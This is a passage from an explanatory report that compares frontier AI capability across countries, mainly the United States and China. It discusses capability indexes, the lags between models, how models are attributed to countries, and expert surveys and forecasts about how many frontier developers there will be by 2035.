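# Which countries will build frontier AI models by 2035, and what forecasters expect

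## What is a frontier model, and what does it mean for a country to have one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best-known examples are the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Companies build them, but governments increasingly treat them as national assets, partly because a model that can draft a contract can often also find security flaws in a computer network, and partly because a country without its own model has to rely on someone else's. In late 2026 the strongest models come from the United States, and China's are some months behind. Governments elsewhere are paying for what they call sovereign AI, meaning models or computing capacity that a country develops or controls for its own purposes.

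The number of countries able to build frontier models in 2035 will depend on chips, money and people. It will also depend, more than one might expect, on how one defines "frontier" and assigns models to countries.

### How developers make a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion of them. The numbers start out random, and training is the process of finding good ones.

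Most of what the weights encode comes from pretraining. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or word fragment). After every batch, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve those predictions. Llama 2's pretraining text contained about 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining requires data, thousands of specialised chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, electricity for weeks or months, and engineers who can keep the run from failing.

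A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. Much of this is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scarce inputs are problems with checkable answers, simulated workplaces for the model to practise in, and chip time to generate the attempts. Gains in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's international expert report. Developers with access to a stronger model can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training their own model on the stronger one's outputs.

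After training a model, the developer has to run it for users. Every answer takes computation, so a popular model uses chips long after its training has ended. Those chips need a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack beside the processor. Serving users brings in revenue, but it uses chips that could otherwise train the next model.

The usual measure of a training effort is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, uses Llama 2 to illustrate two ways of estimating it. The first uses hardware. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, which can do at most about 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that rate, the total is about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes about six operations per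 parameter per token, so 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens give 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results differ by less than a tenth, which is about as close as such estimates get, because Llama 2 is unusually well documented. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Epoch AI gives an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it labels "speculative".

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A hundred A100s, for example, count as about 32 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out memory and networking, so a large group of weak chips can be less useful than its total suggests.

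More compute doesn't translate directly into a better model either. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took little more than a quarter of that on Epoch AI's estimate, and it is far more capable. The name for what changed in between is algorithmic efficiency: how much capability a given amount of compute buys. It rises as methods improve, and followers benefit from it as well as leaders. (Some of Kimi's advantage may come from distillation. Public data don't separate the two.)

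### A moving target

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the second most capable of 148 tracked models when it was released in November 2025. By late 2026 it had dropped to 65th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. A country that built an equally capable model in late 2026 would have done something nobody had managed before late 2025, but it would still be far from the frontier.

The definitions here are therefore based on lag, the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the follower's best one. A frontier model matches the best publicly released model or trails it by no more than about three months. A near-frontier model trails by about three to twelve months, and a model with a longer lag counts as further behind.

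The three-month and twelve-month thresholds are arbitrary, and the number of countries "at the frontier" depends on which one is used. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four. Only the United States was at the frontier during that period under the three-month threshold, but China was also there for most of it under the twelve-month one. Comparing only released models can also change the result, because leading companies sometimes hold back their best work.

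Other definitions give different lists of countries. Epoch AI's database marks a model as "frontier" if it ranked among the top five by training compute when it came out, regardless of its capabilities, which favors developers that spend more on compute. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over seven times the estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) sets a much lower threshold. It includes any model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, which costs some hundreds of thousands of dollars. GPT-5's estimated compute is 660 times that threshold, so a country can appear on the chart without being anywhere near the frontier.

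### Gaps in points and gaps in months

Comparing models requires a common scale. This report mostly uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI, combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. No model has a score on all of them, and old tests stop being useful once every good model gets nearly everything right. The ECI gets around this by linking models through overlapping tests. If models A and B have scores on one test, and B and C have scores on another, then A and C can be compared through B.

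The statistical fit gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, using the values that bring the expected scores, 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), closest to the real ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. A model far above that difficulty is expected to score nearly 100%, so the benchmark can't distinguish between two such models. Doing well on hard benchmarks therefore raises a model's index more than doing well on easy ones.

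The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured in human working time. Scores also change as new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150 in the September 2026 data and 152 in a later edition, so only scores from the same edition can be safely compared.

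There are two more reasons to be cautious about the index. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) do this more aggressively. Nearly all leading Chinese models up to 2025 were open-weight, so the index may slightly overstate China's position. Google DeepMind, one of the developers the index ranks, also funded the paper behind its method, though Epoch AI owns the index and publishes the code.

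The gap between two models can be measured in points or in months, and the two measures can widen by different amounts. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0 in Epoch AI's data, on 20 April 2026. The best American model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored about seven and a half points higher. The first American model to reach 151 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Kimi K2.6, which widened the gap to nearly eleven points, while the lag grew by only three days.

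How many months a 7-point gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, 7 points is six months of progress. But the earlier, non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap is fourteen months.

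Converting points to months can be inaccurate even within the reasoning era. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average, which Epoch AI equated with four months. At 14 points a year, the gap would be nearly seven months. I think the counting rule explains about two months of the difference. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When they instead required the open model's actual estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. The other month or so comes from the frontier moving faster than its trend, as the top score rose at a rate of about 20 points a year between Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.5 Pro in April.

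The comparison of Chinese and American models used yet another rule, which counts scores within one point of each other as equal. Lags in months are comparable only if they were measured in the same way. Months are still a better unit than points for a question about 2035, because nobody knows how many points a year the frontier will be gaining by then. But if progress speeds up, a constant lag of six months will mean a wider gap in ability.

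### Whose model is it?

Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own Californian research group in 2023. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and researchers in Britain, the United States and several other countries. Google can train its models in any of its data centres. Gemini, Google DeepMind's model, is therefore British if judged by headquarters, American if judged by ownership, and a mixture if judged by where the researchers work. It might belong to a country with cheap electricity and no AI researchers if judged by where the chips are.

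Organisations that track AI models have not settled which country to credit either. In a data table that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in that table, so counting every listed country would have put Britain at the top of the world ranking. Yet Epoch AI wrote beside the same data that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Its newer table lists Google DeepMind under the United States only. Our World in Data uses the location of the primary organisation with which a system's authors are affiliated. The choice also affects the measured lags. If Gemini 3 Pro were counted as British, the first American model to match Kimi K2.6 would be GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the American lead in that example would shrink from five months to a little over four.

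In this report, a model belongs to the country whose government has jurisdiction over the company that develops it. Google DeepMind is hard to classify because British law binds the London company, while American law binds the parent that owns the models and pays for the computing. It counts as American below, with a flag because Britain has many of the people who know how to build Gemini. A joint project between several countries would also need a flag. A small precedent is BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that Epoch AI lists under both France and the United States.

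A US government order in June 2026 illustrates the reason for preferring jurisdiction. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government letter on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to do this. In AI, governments had mostly applied such controls to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everybody. British users lost access to Fable 5 even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test its safeguards before the launch.

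The interruption was short. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Americans had lost access as well, and Anthropic's older models had kept working throughout. So the episode is weak evidence that Washington would cut off an ally for years, though it is strong evidence that Washington controls access to such models.

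Having access to a frontier model is different from being able to build one. In most countries, citizens and ministries can pay to use a model on a company's servers abroad, but only as long as the company and its government allow it. Open weights give more lasting access, since nobody can recall a file that a user has already downloaded. But the downloaded model falls behind newer ones, as Claude Opus 4.5 has, and it comes without the training data, chips or team needed to build its successor.

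Hosting the chips is different from having a frontier model. A country may have enormous data centres on its soil that belong to a foreign hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the world's largest cloud facilities. The host gets construction work, tax revenue and probably some bargaining power, since it can regulate the site or cut its electricity. But the hyperscaler decides what the chips compute, within the laws of its home country and the host. A company can also train a model on chips it rents abroad. Under the jurisdiction rule, the model still belongs to the company's home country, though relying on foreign chips makes the supply vulnerable.

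For the 2035 question, a country counts as building frontier models if a company or public body under its jurisdiction can train one, keep the weights, and repeat this a few months later, when the frontier has moved.

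## Which countries make the strongest models now?

The United States makes the strongest models, with China some months behind and every other country much further back. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, at 162.5. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 157.3. The best model from any other country, France's Mistral Medium 3.5, scored 142.5.

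| Model | Developer | Released in 2026 | ECI | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic (US) | 9 June | 162.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI (US) | 23 April | 161.7 | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind (US) | 13 August | 157.1 | – |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba (China) | 2 August | 156.4 | 4.9 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | DeepSeek (China) | 13 August | 155.2 | 6.2 months |
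| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 months |

The last column gives the time since the first American model with at least the same score came out. Small differences in score can change this lag by months. DeepSeek's August model scored a tenth of a point higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, and if it had scored two tenths lower, its lag would be eight months instead of six. The scores have a margin of error of two or three points either way, so the order of the Chinese models is uncertain. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has no model in these data.

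Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Google's best model at the time, and higher than the best from xAI (156.2) and Meta (155.2). Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that scored clearly higher.

Both countries have released stronger models since the September data. The new American models include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Moonshot followed on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as a further-trained version of K3. It has no ECI score yet, but it scored 55 points and ranked fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and the original K3 had 44, according to Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*.

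That near-tie had ended by 4 December, when K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American releases probably widened the gap. The same article reports a lag of only 93 days on the Progress Index, a little-known scale.

### How far behind China has been

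No Chinese model has ever had the top ECI score. The lag Epoch AI found averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Those data end in December 2025, but the September 2026 scores can extend them.

Six Chinese models set a new national best between January and September 2026. At release, they trailed the first equally good American model by between 4.4 months (Kimi K3) and 7.8 months (Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus). Lags at release understate the gap, because it then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. On 15 July the best Chinese model was seven months behind. Kimi K3 came out the next day and cut the lag to 4.4 months, but by 1 September it had grown back to nearly six. Averaged over every day from January to September, the lag was 6.3 months. Epoch AI's figure is seven months, but it counts near-ties differently, so the difference may not be meaningful.

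The longest gap probably followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In the September scores, the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4's score is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released nearly fifteen months later, in June 2024.

The shortest gap is less certain. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 139.7 points in the September data. OpenAI's o1, the first American model with a higher score, came out 34 days earlier. By that measure, China was at the frontier, meaning less than three months behind, for about eight weeks in early 2025. But R1's true score could plausibly be two points lower. If R1 was level with o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, it was more than four months behind, which fits Epoch AI's minimum.

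Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months. This is some evidence that the gap is narrowing, and two organisations estimate similar lags for 2026.

### Measures that show near parity

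Other measures make the two countries look almost level. The best known is in Stanford University's annual AI Index, whose 2026 edition says the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). As of March 2026, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview by 1,503 points to 1,464, or 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

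The points are ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A statistical fit turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. The AI Index also states that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the ECI, and State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* still treats as an open question whether a Chinese model can take and hold first place on a major leaderboard.

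Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, has published a series of percentages. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Chinese models were 6% behind on top benchmarks in June 2026. The gap had been 9% in May and had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. (A figure of about 3% for October has also gone around, but its origin is unclear.)

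Percentage gaps between ECI scores are difficult to interpret. Kimi K3's score is only 3% below Claude Fable 5's, but American companies had passed K3's level 4.4 months before K3 came out, and by September no Chinese model had reached Fable 5's. The percentage also depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 points instead of 130 and 150, K3 would have 57.3 points and Fable 5 would have 62.5. The gap would then be 8%, although the test results and the lag would be the same.

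The Arena figure has the same problem. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing which model is expected to beat which. How often voters prefer the American model is more informative. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 39-point lead means they prefer it about 56% of the time. In May 2023, GPT-4 had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had under 1,000, according to Fortune (2026), so the rate was at least 85%. Chinese models have since gained a lot of ground with Arena's voters.

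But voters mostly see answers to questions that both models can handle. Around the time of the AI Index's March comparison, the best Chinese model on the ECI was Kimi K2.5. The American model with a similar ECI score was GPT-5, which was then seven months old. ByteDance's model may have been better than K2.5, which would make the lag shorter, but it has no ECI score.

Test scores have a natural zero, so "6% behind on benchmarks" is well defined, but the gap shrinks when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that both models score close to 100%. The formula behind the ECI gives an idea of the size of this effect. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2 (a made-up but reasonable value), Kimi K3 should score 97% and Fable 5 should score 99%, a gap of 2 points. If the difficulty is 160, they should score 37% and 62%, a gap of 25 points.

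A measure that relies on older tests will therefore show the gap closing even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Scores can approach the maximum quickly. On SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, they rose from 60% to nearly 100% within a year, according to The Next Web's summary of the AI Index. Bloomberg's record low of 6% came in the same month that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was almost seven months behind on the ECI.

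### Which tests, and which models?

The choice of tests makes a large difference even when the gap is measured in months instead of percentages. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) used the same method to measure Kimi K3's lag on two indexes and found 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. K3 would be a frontier model by the first estimate and near-frontier by the second.

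Part of the explanation is what the indexes contain. By scaling01's count, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are K3's strengths, and the index doesn't account for how hard each test is. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Those benchmarks included very little mathematics and no tests of cybersecurity or of working with very long texts. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

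This could be tuning to the benchmarks, which scaling01 suspects is behind some of the recent Chinese gains. But a company might also put its limited computing power into coding because customers pay for it. In that case K3 would be about as good at coding as its scores suggest, and weaker elsewhere.

New tests that developers haven't had time to prepare for can help show whether a model's high benchmark scores come from tuning. The data company Surge AI has one with 60 difficult software tasks, in which agents have to find their way around unfamiliar systems and spot hidden risks. In its *DAYJOB* results, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.6%, GPT-6 Astra 31.1% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7%. On the Intelligence Index in October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro's weaker result on Surge AI's test may be a sign of tuning, but this is one company's test, and Google's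 Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1% on it. Either Google's model is tuned too, or the test rewards something that OpenAI and Anthropic happen to be good at.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although scaling01 says this may not have been the final version. Anthropic launched the model on 7 April under its restricted Project Glasswing. scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161. The first generally available model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, so Anthropic may have been two months ahead of the best publicly available models.

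Unreleased models make little difference to K3's lag. Mythos Preview had passed K3's level by 24 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so publicly nine days later. Unreleased models matter more for estimating how long China will need to match the best that American companies already have. Extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after the launch of Mythos Preview. That forecast used a preliminary score for K3 that was almost two points too low, so the wait may be somewhat shorter.

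### The reports of a nine-month lag

A larger number appeared in the news in late November 2026, when the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) stated that Chinese models "may" fall behind by up to nine months. The likely source is a Reuters story from the day before, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) traces that week's coverage to Reuters and the technology news site The Information, both of which relied on unnamed insiders.

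The insiders described delays, which they attributed to new American restrictions on renting chips overseas and better defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but was now aiming for the end of the year and might slip into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

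None of this measures how good Chinese models are, and the delay at Moonshot depends on something that hasn't happened yet. If Kimi K3 were still the best Chinese model in early December, the ECI lag would also be nine months, since GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March. But K3.1 Pro scored 11 points more than K3 on the Intelligence Index, so the real lag is almost certainly shorter.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that the capabilities of Chinese models come partly from Chinese chips, data and researchers and partly from American sources, including distillation. Every figure in this section measures the lag while Chinese companies have both, so none shows how large it would be if they lost the American sources.

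### How many companies are in the race?

The AI Index also counts "notable" models, a much looser standard than frontier models. The Next Web gives the Index's 2025 totals as 50 for the United States and 30 for China, which had 15 the year before. Other reports on the same Index give 59 and 35. Both pairs of figures amount to about five American models for every three Chinese ones.

Three American companies made all 13 models that have held the ECI lead since September 2024. OpenAI made ten, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) names the same three as the real contenders, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia behind them.

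The Chinese group is larger, and its lead changes more often. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the top Chinese spot on the ECI changed hands ten times among DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, while the American lead changed hands five times. Some of the Chinese margins were tiny, so a few of those changes may be noise. Behind these four, Gul lists ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and several others that maintain their own models. Newcomers can also gain traffic quickly. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series had nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of that month. Traffic partly reflects price, so these figures are better evidence that customers find the models useful than that the models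 are near the frontier.

Gul argues that this breadth protects China, because one or two companies can fall behind while others keep the country competitive. That seems right for ordinary failures such as a botched training run, since a country's lag depends only on its best model. Breadth offers less protection when the companies share a supplier. According to the November reports, Z.ai and Moonshot were both worried about new American chip restrictions, which also affect any other Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips abroad.

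## What do forecasters and experts expect by 2035?

Experts disagree about how many organisations will be able to build frontier models in 2035. In the most direct survey, 46% of respondents leaned towards two or three and 54% towards dozens. Nearly all forecasts that name countries are about the United States and China, and most favour the United States to stay ahead. Nobody appears to have published a probability that a third country will reach the frontier.

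### Two or three builders, or dozens?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, ran the survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026. It emailed its individual and corporate members and members of a global network of foreign-policy institutes. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. Of these, 237 covered the whole questionnaire and 119 covered only the first two sections, which include the questions about who will build frontier AI. Among the 232 people who described their background, 84% were based in North America and 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research.

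The Council on Foreign Relations' questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, treats the frontier as changing over time. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how concentrated or diffused they expected frontier capabilities to be by 2035. One end meant that two or three actors could build frontier systems, and the other meant that dozens could do so independently.

The 46% and 54% are the shares of respondents on each side of the slider's midpoint, so someone who leaned slightly towards diffusion counts the same as someone who chose the extreme. But only 10% gave a score between 40 and 60, about half the share expected if answers were spread evenly, and the rest clustered towards the two ends. An average of the answers would therefore describe a future that hardly any respondent expects, with perhaps ten or fifteen builders.

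If "actors" means companies, "two or three actors" fairly describes late 2026. On that reading, the 46% expect little change over the next nine years, while the 54% expect a large one.

That change could happen without any new countries, because CFR counted both states and non-state actors. The United States and China already have more than a dozen companies between them that train their own large models. If most of those companies caught up and some newcomers joined them, the two countries alone could have dozens of frontier builders. If there were only two or three actors, they could all be American.

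Older respondents were much less likely to expect concentration. Only 32% of the 95 respondents aged 65 or older expected it, compared with 53% of the 64 people aged 50 to 64 and 61% of the 65 people aged 35 to 49. About 57% of the two younger groups combined expected concentration, so the survey's overall lean towards diffusion comes from its oldest respondents. The reason for the age difference is unclear. People over 65 have watched computers spread from a few institutions to nearly every home, which may have shaped their guess, but they may also differ from the others in profession or in how closely they follow AI.

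CFR also asked respondents how confident they were, and Brandt and Segal describe the answers as humble. At first sight, this seems inconsistent with the clustering at the ends of the slider. One possible explanation is that respondents could choose only one position, so anyone who thought concentration and diffusion were about equally likely, and anything in between unlikely, had no good way to show that.

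### Why the answers divide

Brandt and Segal suggest in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that the split reflects two views of AI development.

The first is that scaling will continue to work. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, explains scaling laws as the idea that models improve at predictable rates as developers increase model size, data and computing power. If this continues, any company can get a better model by spending more. But each improvement takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so eventually only a few organisations will be able to afford to compete. Segal notes that many leaders of frontier labs expect the laws to hold, in which case superintelligence (an AI that surpasses humans in every field) could arrive in three to five years, well before 2035. Other researchers are more sceptical.

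The second view is that better algorithms, new kinds of models or better chips will make frontier models smaller and cheaper, so many more developers can build them. Supporters could point to Kimi K2.5's advantage over GPT-4.

The two views can both be partly right, although Brandt and Segal call them incompatible. A more efficient method makes any given level of capability cheaper, but the leaders can use the same method, and with far more chips they can push the frontier further. A country that could afford to match the best model of 2026 might then be just as far behind the best model of 2035. Efficiency will bring in new builders only if extra compute stops giving much of a lead, or if followers adopt new methods faster than leaders can exploit them.

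Another explanation, which Brandt and Segal also mention, is that respondents may have understood diffusion differently. Someone who counts a ministry running a downloaded model as having frontier AI will expect more diffusion than someone who counts only organisations that can train such a model. The slider's label referred to independent development, but CFR designed the whole questionnaire to take ten to twelve minutes, and some people probably read the label quickly. CFR didn't ask respondents to explain their slider positions, so its results can't show how much of the split comes from each cause.

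### Events that could change the outcome

CFR then asked respondents how each of seven events would change their estimates if it happened within the next three years. The answers show what respondents think a treaty, for example, would do, not whether they expect one.

Over 60% said that frontier capability would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading lab or took direct control of it. A similar share said the same of a serious accident or security incident with international repercussions, and 53% said it of a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China. Brandt and Segal found this last result somewhat unexpected because the two countries already compete so fiercely. They suggest this is because a conflict would make both governments invest more and guard their advances more closely.

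The argument that nationalisation would lead to concentration seems similar. A government that runs a lab can keep its methods secret and decide who uses its models. But a country that had been content to rent American models might respond by paying for its own, so that it couldn't be cut off. It's unclear whether it could succeed by 2035.

Forty-three percent of respondents said a binding international treaty would concentrate capability. This surprised Brandt and Segal, who think respondents may have had nuclear arms control in mind, where agreements limit how many countries have the weapons. Few respondents seem to expect such a treaty, since over 80% predicted that international AI governance would be more fragmented than coherent. Asked what would drive a binding agreement if one did emerge, respondents most often chose a bilateral deal between the US and China. An agreement between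 the two leading countries could well include rules that keep other countries out.

In contrast, more than 65% of respondents expected each of two other events to spread frontier capability. One was the release of an open-source model that matches the frontier. This would require a real change, because open models have been trailing the best closed ones by months. A single release would probably spread the frontier for only a few months, since other countries would still lack the means to build a successor. A steady series of releases would have a much larger effect.

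The other was a coalition of Global South states that sets up shared computing infrastructure and starts training frontier-class models without relying on American or Chinese technology. Such a coalition would spread capability almost by definition, since it would itself be a new frontier builder. Yet up to a third of respondents did not think it would, perhaps because they doubted that its models would keep up.

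The seventh event was large-scale protest against AI. Here 54% expected little effect, 25% expected diffusion and 22% expected concentration.

### The question that names the countries

CFR also asked respondents what the AI frontier will most likely look like by 2035. The options were a duopoly of the United States and China with a substantial gap over everyone else, a duopoly with several near-peer state competitors, genuine multipolarity with five or more actors at or near the frontier, dominance by either the United States or China with the other far behind, and "other".

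This question is much closer to a forecast of how many countries will build frontier models, and everyone who completed that section had to answer it. Brandt and Segal's written accounts of the results cover most of the policy questions but don't include the answers to this one. The slider is not a substitute for it, because a person who expects an American and Chinese duopoly with fifteen strong companies on each side might have put the slider at either end, depending on whether they took "actors" to mean countries or companies.

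Even with the answers, some ambiguity would remain. If the United States and China led in 2035 and Britain, France and South Korea were close behind, the second and third options would both fit. None of the named options covers exactly three or four frontier countries, though that is one of the more plausible ways for the number to rise.

CFR did publish answers to a related question about poorer countries. It asked which mechanism would be most likely to open new development paths for the Global South, if any did. According to Brandt and Segal, 64% chose a change in AI itself, away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and compute. The nearest option on the questionnaire was AI becoming a low-cost, general-purpose technology. Respondents could pick only one mechanism, so at most 36% chose the option that these countries would build significant AI infrastructure of their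 own. Most respondents therefore thought cheap AI, which could come from abroad, was more likely to help poorer countries than building their own infrastructure.

### Who will lead in technology?

In November and December 2025, the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners about the world ten years ahead. It asked them a broader question, which country would be the leading power in technological innovation. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47% named the United States and 44% named China.

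That leaves at most 9% for every other country, which suggests that very few of these experts expect a European, Indian or Gulf country to be in first place. The other 91% may still expect a third country to build frontier models, since a country can be at the frontier without leading, and the question was about technology in general.

The 44% is the share of people who think China is the most likely leader, not the probability that China will lead. If all 447 had believed that China had a 44% chance and the United States a 47% chance, all of them would have named the United States.

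According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the respondents came from 72 countries, but 231 were American citizens and only one was Chinese. Aylward and colleagues found that people from the Global South rated China's future power higher than others did, so a sample with fewer Americans might well have put China first.

Respondents were more confident about China's economy, with 58% expecting it to be the world's top economic power by 2036 and 33% expecting the United States to be. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, two of the Atlantic Council's economics staff, replied in the same publication that the majority was very likely wrong. They calculated that China's economy would not pass America's until 2041 at 2025 growth rates, and noted that the vast majority of the world's AI investment was going to the United States. If the respondents' view of technology rested partly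 on an outdated view of China's growth, the near-tie would be too generous to China. However, China's record in AI doesn't depend only on the size of its economy. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with much less money.

In the Atlantic Council survey, 70% of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade, up from 50% two years earlier. A majority of CFR's respondents thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate frontier AI. The two surveys had different respondents, and an attack on Taiwan might not draw in the United States. Still, anyone who accepts both majority views should expect somewhat fewer frontier builders in 2035 than present trends suggest.

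### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' estimates of the probability of future events into a community forecast. For its question *Will China have the largest AI model in 2035?* (2024), the latest available forecast, from October 2025, was 25%, based on answers from 17 people. In January 2025, the forecast was 22%, based on answers from nine people, and Metaculus showed a range of 10% to 40% around it. The forecast therefore barely changed during the year in which DeepSeek-R1 made headlines.

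The question is about size, and the largest model isn't always the best, as Grok 4 showed. Ambiguous cases also count as "yes", which should raise the forecast a little. More importantly, having the largest model is much harder than being at the frontier. China could have the second-largest model in 2035, released a month after an American one, and the answer would be "no". A forecaster who gives China a 25% chance of having the largest model should probably give it a considerably higher chance of having a frontier model.

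Other open questions on the site cover things that would affect the outcome:

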